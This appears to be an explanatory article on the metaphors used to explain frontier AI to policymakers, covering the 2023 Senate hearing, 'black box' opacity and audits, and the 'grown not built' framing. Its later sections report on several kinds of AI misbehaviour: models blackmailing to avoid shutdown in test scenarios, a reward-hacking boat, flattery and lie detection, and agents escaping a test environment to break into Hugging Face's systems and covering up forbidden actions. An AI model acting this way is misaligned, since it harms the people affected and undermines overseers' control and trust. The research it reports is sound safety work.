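# Metaphors and analogies used to explain frontier AI to policymakers

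## What does a comparison do when it is used to explain AI to a policymaker?

Metaphors and analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) describe AI systems in terms of something more familiar, such as a tool, a brain, a weapon or a new kind of electricity. Researchers, company executives and campaigners use them to explain frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to legislators, officials and diplomats. Few of these policymakers have the time or training to study the systems directly, so a good comparison saves them a lot of work. Most comparisons also imply something about what could go wrong and who should deal with it, and scholars of technology law argue that these implications end up in regulation.

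### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb (Hendrix, 2023). He said the printing press had spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, while the atom bomb was also a huge breakthrough, but its consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company thought AI could be "a printing press moment" if people worked together to make it one.

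Neither comparison suggests what Congress should set up, so the senators drew many others from more ordinary parts of government. Lindsey Graham moved from the bomb to the nuclear power station, which nobody can build without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that governs construction. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and Graham concluded that Congress should create an agency able to grant licences and take them away. When Peter Welch made the same comparison near the end, Altman called it "a great analogy". The bomb and the power station are both nuclear, but they suggest quite different policies, because a government that licenses a power station wants the electricity.

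Marcus preferred a comparison with medicine. He said a developer should have to show outside scientists that a system's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it to a hundred million people, as a drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He also suggested an international body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Cory Booker compared AI to the car, which solved New York's horse manure problem but brought road deaths and exhaust fumes, and is now regulated by several federal agencies. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked about nutrition labels.

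Montgomery said AI "is just a tool" and that tools serve different purposes, so Congress should regulate particular uses and not the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so. Later, when Booker raised the example of the car agencies, she agreed that she could imagine a need for something similar.

The transcript doesn't quite show that the comparison produces the policy. Altman also called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", but he still wanted licences, though for more powerful future systems rather than for what models could already do. Hawley, who had offered both the printing press and the atom bomb as comparisons, proposed letting injured people sue rather than creating an agency or a treaty, because he thought regulators usually end up serving the industries they oversee. Montgomery told the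 senators that IBM had been calling for use-by-use regulation for years, so in her case the policy may well have come before the tool comparison.

Some speakers also questioned the comparisons. Dick Durbin set aside the nuclear examples, saying that the US government had been involved in nuclear technology from the first day, whereas private companies were building AI and no border contained it. Altman answered that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent and that governments might gain similar control over AI through the small number of firms that supply the necessary chips. He rejected a different comparison when several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not repeat the mistake. Altman replied that "this is not social media" and that the response has to differ, because a person uses ChatGPT alone and whatever it writes spreads through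 other channels.

### From source to institution

A metaphor describes one thing in the words of another, often without the speaker saying that it is a comparison. Booker used one when he said that nobody could put this genie back in the bottle. An analogy is an explicit comparison from which the speaker draws conclusions about the less familiar thing, as Graham did with the power station. The familiar thing is called the source, and the thing it is meant to explain, here AI, is called the target. A frame is broader than either a metaphor or an analogy. It is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features, causes and remedies stand out, and one word can be enough to create it. A framing effect is a change in people's judgments caused by the presentation while the facts stay the same.

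Some metaphors become so embedded in law or policy that people stop noticing them. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls these foundational metaphors. Maas otherwise uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process them similarly. Still, a legislator can more easily argue with a comparison that someone has stated than with one that goes unnoticed.

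The target of these comparisons, a frontier model, consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. First, the model predicts the next word or word fragment over an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Further training then rewards useful answers and completed tasks, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

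People are tempted to use analogies even in this account. In written testimony excerpted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, Altman called the models of 2023 "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to a phone's auto-complete function, at a much larger scale. That comparison fits the first stage of training better than the later ones.

In a complete argument by comparison, the speaker picks a source and applies one of its features to AI. The speaker then uses that feature to identify a problem, a responsible actor, a policy instrument, and an institution to run it, in that order. Graham compared AI to a power station, a useful installation that can do widespread harm if built badly. The problem is then unsafe construction, the builder is responsible, the instrument is a licence, and the institution is a commission that issues it. Speakers at the hearing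 mostly went straight from the source to the last step or two, so the middle columns below are a reconstruction.

| Source | Feature carried over | Problem | Responsible actor | Instrument | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power station (Graham, Welch) | Useful, but failure harms many people | Unsafe construction | Developer | Revocable licence | New licensing agency |
| New drug (Marcus) | Side effects unknown before wide use | Mass release without outside review | Developer | Safety case before release, monitoring after it | Agency like the FDA |
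| Car (Booker) | Everyday benefits with everyday casualties | Accidents and side effects | Manufacturer | Safety rules | Specialised agencies |
| Packaged food (Blumenthal) | Buyers cannot see what is inside | Output of unknown reliability | Developer | Labels and scorecards | Independent testing laboratories |
| Social media (Graham) | Growth under legal immunity | Injury without redress | Company | Liability | Courts |
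| Tool (Montgomery) | Harm depends on the use | Dangerous applications | Companies that build or deploy it | Rules for high-risk uses | Mainly existing regulators |

Laying out the steps of a comparison lets a policymaker accept some and reject others. Durbin doubted that the institution would have any power over the actors, but he did not dispute that AI might be dangerous.

### Where metaphors act on policy

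Comparisons can matter outside hearings too. Maas distinguishes five stages, beginning with invention. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and money in the field. In the Soviet Union, philosophers' hostility to comparing people with machines led to a view of computers as "tools to think with", and research there moved away from thinking machines.

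The next stage is the study of a technology's effects, where a description influences which disciplines get involved. Legal scholars, for instance, engaged more readily with software once people compared code to legal text. At the following stage, setting the regulatory agenda, descriptions can affect whether politicians take up an issue at all. Vivid language about wounds helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, though it has helped the campaign against "killer robots" less.

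Once a government has decided to act, metaphors affect which problems and remedies it considers. Officials who think of AI systems as products will turn to product safety law, which is poorly suited to dangers that arise during development and to damage to fundamental rights that doesn't look like consumer harm. Maas also cites an experiment in which calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" changed which remedies people recommended.

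The last stage takes place in legislatures and courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the technology instead compared the programs to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, which would make training much easier to defend under copyright law. There is a similar dispute over Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court may extend some of that protection to a chatbot if it sees the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but if it sees the chatbot as an author of new content, the company behind it could be liable for its false statements.

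Internet policy has the longest record of such effects. For more than a decade the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this framing expanded the armed forces' role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and influenced how lawyers applied international law to cyber operations. But the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, observes that "cyberspace" could equally suggest a separate new frontier, or one more jurisdiction with property rules and state control.

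Data has likewise been compared to several things. Comparing it to oil implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it and that states compete for it, and leaves its origins largely unquestioned. Comparing it to sunlight suggests a common resource for everyone to share, with some loss of privacy. Those who compare data to a public utility want public investment and bodies to look after it, and those who call it labour want ownership rights for the people who generate it.

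These histories show that a metaphor was in circulation while a policy took shape, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the policy would have been different if people had used a different metaphor. The Pentagon had solid reasons to defend its networks whatever anyone called them, and a department that wanted a larger role would have found "domain" a convenient word. The same doubt applies to Montgomery's use of "tool" at the hearing.

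For AI itself, Maas collected 55 analogies and noted what each emphasises to policymakers. They fall into five groups, with one example of each here:

- **Essence, or what AI is:** "god-like AI" suggests a force beyond human understanding or control.
- **Operation, or how it works:** "foundation model" draws attention to errors that pass from a base system into everything built on it, and so to the developer's liability.
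- **Relation, or how people stand towards it:** "frontier model" implies danger and opportunity in a region with little organised oversight.
- **Function, or what people use it for:** "the new electricity" points to uses in every sector and to the distribution of the gains.
- **Impact, or its side effects:** "societal pollutant" directs concern to the quality of online information.

Maas's collection includes "driver of structural incentive shifts", a plain description that doesn't obviously compare AI to anything. Its entries also conflict. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box", which implies that nobody can work out how a system functions, with "organism", which implies that researchers can discover how it develops and functions. Maas does not rank the entries or call any of them false, and holds that a metaphor is only more or less suitable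 for a given purpose. That seems too lenient, because some comparisons imply claims that an engineer can check. Maas's own list of risks includes analogies that wrongly attribute characteristics to a technology.

### When the label is the frame

"Frontier" shows how a comparison can become an ordinary name. A name can also frame an issue without comparing it to something else, and President Donald Trump provided a clear example in 2026. On 29 September he signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and that the order defines the new term using the existing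 statutory definition of AI, so only the name changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that Trump's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a legal definition.

Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" justified the change by citing the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". The government's AI website, now headed *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, announces a race for "global dominance in super intelligence". Describing AI development as a race presents losing as the problem and makes restraint look like a handicap. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development.

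The word "super" can also prompt caution. Trump himself said in early December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that some care was necessary. By Giella's account, use of the new term has been uneven. Officials have mostly complied, but a State Department page that introduces its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "AI". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same, except when referring to frontier models that come close to deserving the new term.

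Lieu's exception matters because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. AI developers generally use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, the kind of system Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban. Under the order's definition, a ban on super intelligence would cover any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including spam filters.

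## What does "black box" tell a regulator, and what does it hide?

Like "frontier", "black box" is a comparison that has become an ordinary name. Berjon explains in *Fear the Black Box* that engineers use it for a system whose inputs and outputs they can observe but whose inner workings are unknown. They often don't mind, because someone wiring up a circuit may only need to know what a component does. In law and policy the phrase became a complaint. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, helped to establish it there with *The Black Box Society* (2015). The book's subtitle refers to "the secret algorithms that control money and information", and "secret" implies that somebody knows how the algorithms work and could reveal it.

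Later writers also applied the phrase to machine-learning systems that their own developers struggle to understand. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues on the resulting confusion: "The black box is a trade secret. It's inscrutable. It's both."

A regulator needs to know which kind of opacity "black box" refers to, because the remedies differ. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out three kinds that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. The first is intentional concealment, where a company keeps information about its system to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information may be available but the person reading it lacks the training to follow it. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human reasoning, so that even an expert with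 full access cannot say why the system produced a given result. Roughly, concealment calls for disclosure duties, illiteracy for a right to an explanation, and the mismatch for research or limits on where anyone may use the system.

### Secrecy and disclosure duties

New York City assigns children to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers. Both components are simple, but the city does not disclose the process to parents. According to Cofone and Strandburg, officials cite trade secrecy and a fear that parents would game the system.

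Cofone and Strandburg think that the two excuses for secrecy, gaming and trade secrets, cover much less than officials and companies suppose. People can game a system only if it relies on loose stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know, and if they can easily change their details without becoming more deserving. Nobody can game their age or the developer's choice of training data. Trade secrecy is meant to let innovators recover their costs, and a developer that builds a system to order for a public agency has already recovered them through the contract. The trade secrecy claim is stronger for an off-the-shelf commercial product.

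One proposed remedy starts with error rates for different groups of people, which a company can publish without revealing its design or helping anyone cheat. If the rates showed a suspicious pattern, the company would have to justify itself or disclose more. US courts have been more deferential to companies. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts how they allowed the scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, to go unexplained because the program was proprietary, provided that the decision also had a separate rationale.

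Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026) requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank or an employer. The developer must give them instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. But the developer must describe the system's ability to explain its own output only "where applicable", which allows for systems that have no such ability.

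These duties are not yet in force. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Complexity and the right to an explanation

Disclosure to a bank does little for a customer the bank turns down, so the EU's privacy law also gives rights to individuals. When a company makes certain important decisions about someone by automated means, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether those words amount to a right to an explanation.

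In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled what a firm must explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

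That suggestion is clever because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. A lender can change the income figure in an application, run the assessment again and report whether the result changes. But the customer learns only what would have changed the result, and with thousands of interacting inputs, there may be many different changes that would have done so.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. In BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), European consumer groups, which campaigned for the right, ask for enough insight to challenge a decision. Read literally, though, the article requires a bank to explain only its own procedure and the part that AI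 played in it. The bank might be able to do that without knowing how the model reached its score. The high-risk rules that the Future of Privacy Forum lists as postponed are all in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The right may therefore already exist in law, even though the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't yet apply.

More information does not necessarily help the person who receives it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that even the source code, weights and training data would give a person affected by an AI system nothing to act on. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with legal experts, found that even lawyers can struggle to understand the output of technical explanation methods. A right to an explanation therefore needs someone to put the information into terms the affected person can understand and use.

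### Weights that developers cannot explain

Nobody can translate an explanation for policymakers if none exists. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI, regards this opacity as intrinsic to large models, because even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a particular output. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* notes that in another sense such networks are not opaque. Anyone with the weights can carry out every multiplication and read every intermediate number, but still lacks an account of what those numbers mean.

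Interpretability research tries to supply that account by working out from a model's internals how it produces its behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) gives an idea of the field's progress. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether an auditor could tell when a language model was lying. They used four models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, each with 24 to 72 billion weights, and a set of replies already labelled as lies or honest answers.

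For each reply, they recorded what an auditor would see at increasing levels of access. The first level was the text alone, and the second added the probabilities the model had assigned to words. Later levels added the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, one layer at a time from the output inwards. They then trained a probe, a very small neural network, to sort lies from honest replies using only what each level revealed. At each new level, they froze what the probe had already learned and trained an additional part to measure how much the extra access contributed. Finally, they tested the probe on replies that were not used in training.

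Only the first layer of activations was crucial. More examples or a larger probe helped modestly. So the internals of these models contain usable traces of lying, and an auditor can find them without seeing everything.

The results were less clear for kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training examples. More access did not always help with these, although a larger probe still did. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their method is for researchers who already know the right answers, and that a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same access. Earlier work they cite found that existing lie detectors fail systematically on some types of lies, especially those that the conversation alone does not reveal, which are the ones a regulator would most want help detecting. The probe also only indicates whether a model lied, so its result might justify a closer look at the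 model but could not show a court why it lied.

Goyal and colleagues mention another encouraging experiment, an auditing game in which one team received a model's weights and training data and another could only send it queries. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective. Because that team also had the training data, the result is clearer evidence for the value of generous access than for the value of interpretability.

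Until such methods improve, a government gains little by demanding explanations that nobody can yet provide. It can respond to this kind of opacity by funding research on them and keeping these models out of decisions that it owes people an explanation for.

### The decisions behind the box

In a survey of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas notes that "black box" draws policymakers' attention to opacity and a lack of accountability. But Maas also says the phrase can play down the human choices and value judgments behind a system and make the technology look impossible to change.

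*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) had already developed this objection at length. Kroll argues that somebody always decides that a system is fit for some purpose, and must have reasons for that decision. A regulator can examine those reasons without following the calculation. An advertising company may be unable to explain why one person saw a particular advertisement, but it pays for the system because it has measured the clicks and the profits. A lender's model might rely on a real correlation between dressing well and repaying loans. A competent reviewer should still reject that model, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

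Kroll has little faith in a right to an explanation. Explaining one decision cannot reveal that a system treats a whole group unfairly, and a plausible explanation may make a bad model seem credible. Kroll would rather require developers to record their assumptions, requirements and tests, much as aircraft engineers specify properties that must always hold. Kroll calls it "malpractice" to let a program learn from data without asking what the results should capture.

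Amazon's experience with a CV-screening program supports Kroll, because nobody had to explain the program's inner workings before Amazon could find the problem and act on it. As Cofone and Strandburg recount, Amazon discovered through testing that the program systematically disadvantaged women, and then scrapped it.

Researchers at the companies that build AI have nevertheless said that the difficulty is real. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar, of Microsoft Research, warned that explaining models might become intractable as they grow, and doubted that people could expect an explanation for every prediction. Sarkar was fairly relaxed about this because a model can be useful even when the explanation of it is wrong, but a patient or a defendant might be more concerned.

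Kroll and Sarkar disagree less than they seem to. Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanically, and Sarkar does not deny that people choose how to use them. They differ on how much the lack of a mechanical explanation matters. For a credit model with a single purpose, good tests and documented reasons may well be enough. Kroll's argument is weaker for frontier models. They have no single purpose, and training can give them behaviour that nobody programmed, so tests for the expected uses cover less of what they might do.

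Much remains open to inspection even when a model's inner workings are opaque. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators don't need to understand the agents' weights to ask who designed that environment and who judged it secure.

Another reply to the worry is that human minds are black boxes too, and people trust them anyway. Berjon criticises a version of this argument as unwarranted confidence. *Rational Opacity*, a United Nations University article, grants that human institutions have never been fully transparent. But people can question a flawed human judgment and appeal against it, which is much harder with a system that processes millions of decisions a day.

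### What auditors mean by "black-box access"

Auditors use "black box" much as engineers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the architecture. Grey-box access lies in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it to include some internal numbers and permission to train the model further. Auditors may also want "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the company's own test results.

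*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the legal minimum, because it yields direct evidence of how a particular system behaves and an auditor can easily repeat the queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for more than this, because white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly. *Expanding External Access* points out that a model's safety filters can hide its capabilities, and that query limits can leave an auditor with too little data.

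How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on the question. Goyal and colleagues ran two further experiments on small classifiers. In one, the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, and extra queries and computing power improved the estimate more than access to the internals did. In the other, the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another, and access to the internals was decisive. A law that set one level of access for every audit would therefore require too much for some audits and too little for others.

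In practice the developer usually decides how much access outsiders get. After the Hugging Face breach, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less than black-box access to it. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from their report.

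Auditors call a system a black box when they aren't allowed to see inside it, while policymakers often mean that nobody can understand it. A system can fit one description without fitting the other. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, which gives them white-box access, but the models remain hard to explain. New York's parents see only the results of a school lottery, though they could probably follow its rules. A legislator who confuses the two senses may conclude that inspecting AI is pointless, or that giving auditors access to the weights would explain how a model works.

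Writing on audits can encourage the first mistake. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that companies' growing secrecy makes black-box techniques "more desirable". This is only because secrecy has ruled out the alternatives, and a regulator with the power to demand access does not have to accept that limit.

The AI Act gives the European Commission such a power over general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection for sending queries to a model, and it usually gives black-box access. An inspector of conventional software would ask for source code, but a frontier model's source code mainly sets out how to train and run the weights, which the article does not mention. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include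 the weights, though a company might dispute that. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to implementing acts, in which the Commission could name the weights.

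## Is frontier AI grown rather than built, and is it an alien mind?

No programmer wrote the weights that determine how a frontier model behaves. People in the AI industry often explain this by saying they grow models rather than build them. The comparison describes the weights fairly well but leaves out the many deliberate choices developers make. "Alien mind", which tends to follow "grown" in the same argument, is a much bigger claim with weaker support.

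### Where "grown" came from

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits the phrase to Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company and a pioneer of interpretability. Olah gave a fuller version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, comparing a network's architecture to a scaffold and its training objective to the light a plant grows towards.

In April 2025 Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, used the phrase to explain why developers don't understand their own products. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows in detail why it chose one word over another. Amodei compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. He called this lack of understanding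 "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which seems exaggerated. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing what it was, and doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the idea to make a more alarming argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). A critical review in Mind Matters (2025) breaks the book's core argument into three steps: developers grow modern AI rather than crafting it, whoever grows something loses control over what it becomes, and the resulting "alien minds" will develop goals of their own and most likely kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

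Mind Matters questions whether developers grow AI at all. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, by Internet of Bugs, lists "grown, not crafted" among the most pernicious statements in the book it criticizes. But the weaker step in the argument is the inference that people can't control what they grow. This is false as a general rule, since farmers and brewers control what they grow well enough to sell products that meet a standard. Experiments are needed to determine how much control AI developers have.

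So far, developers and campaigners have used the word "grown" more than legislators have. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, senators mostly compared AI to manufactured things, such as cars, packaged food and power stations. Existing regulators know how to regulate these because a manufacturer can usually hand over a design and explain what each part is for.

### One weight, one update

A toy example shows what "grown" gets right. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of France is" and can answer only "Paris" or "Lyon". It has a single weight, *w*, which starts at −0.20. The sentence reaches that weight as a number, *x* = 2. The model multiplies the two to get a score of −0.40, and a standard formula turns the score into the probability of answering "Paris":

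*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wx*)) = 1 / (1 + e^0.40) ≈ 0.40

The correct answer in the training text is "Paris", so *p* should be close to 1. The training program measures the error as −ln *p*, which shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1. It then calculates how the error would change if the weight went up slightly. For this formula, the slope is:

(*p* − 1) × *x* = (0.40 − 1) × 2 ≈ −1.20

The slope is negative, so a higher weight would mean a smaller error. The program moves the weight in that direction by the size of the slope times a small number called the learning rate, here 0.1:

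new *w* = −0.20 + (0.1 × 1.20) = −0.08

With the new weight, the probability of "Paris" rises from 40% to 46%. A second update of the same kind raises it to 51%, so the right answer is now the most likely one.

Nobody decided that the weight should be −0.08, and the number means nothing on its own. Training a frontier model repeats this procedure on billions of weights at once, over trillions of words, and the weights come to depend on one another. To that extent, "grown" is a good description.

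But people chose the formula, the learning rate, the measure of error and the text. If the text had wrongly given "Lyon" as the answer, the same program would have lowered the weight to −0.28 and made the model less accurate.

Other comparisons for training give people a larger or smaller role. Holly Elmore's *AI is found, not designed* describes training as a search that stops when any small change to the weights would make the model perform worse. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, considers this basically the same process as natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison to argue that training won't reliably produce the goals developers want. Their example is that humans invented condoms even though evolution selected them purely for reproducing.

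*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than like breeding animals, where someone decides which traits to keep. That seems closer to the truth, although a breeder can only choose among existing animals, while the training program calculates a useful direction in which to adjust every weight. Breeding can also produce traits nobody intended, such as the breathing problems pugs developed when breeders selected for flat faces. The Netherlands responded by restricting the breeding of dogs with very short muzzles.

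### What the developer chooses

In a footnote to his plant comparison, Amodei notes that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Developers also choose what to reward, what to test and when to release the model. A regulator can ask about each of these choices.

| Choice | Example | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A version of the Transformer, the standard design for language models | Can anyone monitor the model's reasoning? |
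| Data | Added stories about AIs that behave well | What did you add, remove or leave unchecked? |
| Objective | Points for a high score in a video game | Can the model earn the reward without doing the task? |
| Tests | Scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone | Which intended uses did you leave out? |
| Release | Chat only, or access to tools and accounts as well | What did you know about its failures by then? |

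The video game example comes from a December 2016 blog post by Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Clark (2025) recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the boat never finished the race. It kept circling through a barrel worth a lot of points, hitting walls and setting itself on fire, because it could go on scoring that way for ever.

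Nobody programmed the boat to do this, so the example supports those who say that developers grow AI. It also shows that the developers caused the fault by rewarding points when they wanted the boat to win the race. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about chatbots that flatter their users. Training often rewarded flattery, and training strengthens whatever most easily produces the rewarded behaviour, whether or not the programmer wanted it. The supplement contrasts this with a crafted AI, which engineers could try to give the goal of truly helping people.

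### How well training shapes behaviour

The best recent evidence on control comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then tried different ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their test scenarios gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Without the added training, the model acted unethically 22% of the time.

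The obvious remedy, showing the model about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations, reduced the rate only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then changed the examples so that the AI also discussed its values and explained its decision. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with a twenty-eighth as much text by using quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. None of these examples showed an AI being tempted. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

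They also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. In a separate experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. According to *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the constitution is 20,000 words long. Anthropic uses it directly in training, which has no counterpart in growing a plant.

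So developers can deliberately change a model's behaviour a great deal, but they are much less able to predict what will work. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised that adding descriptions of software tools to training exercises helped even when the tools were of no use in those exercises. On one test, Claude behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The researchers also say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions in situations they haven't tested.

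Good behaviour in one setting may also not carry over to others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. A regulator could not have learned this from the blackmail score alone.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from the constitution documents survived further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. That is encouraging, but this training was meant to make the model harmless, so it was the kind least likely to undo them.

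Evidence from later in 2026 is just as mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

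Removing knowledge from a model seems harder than changing how it behaves. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of them appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Developers have no dependable equivalent to a car maker taking out a dangerous part.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey leads interpretability work at the company that reported the successes in May.

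These findings don't support the claim that growing a model means losing control of it. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but he remained very worried about future ones. Both parts of his view fit the evidence, since developers can correct a fault once they have found and measured it but can't yet promise that the correction will hold in a new setting or a more capable model. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company's tests of its own methods, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results.

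### Testing, and who pays when it fails

If a developer cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design, somebody has to test the finished model. The "grown" metaphor therefore supports testing before release, monitoring afterwards and some doubt about any developer's assurances. Governments already apply such rules to things people literally grow. Vaccine makers, for example, often use living cells, and regulators require them to test each batch as well as describe the process.

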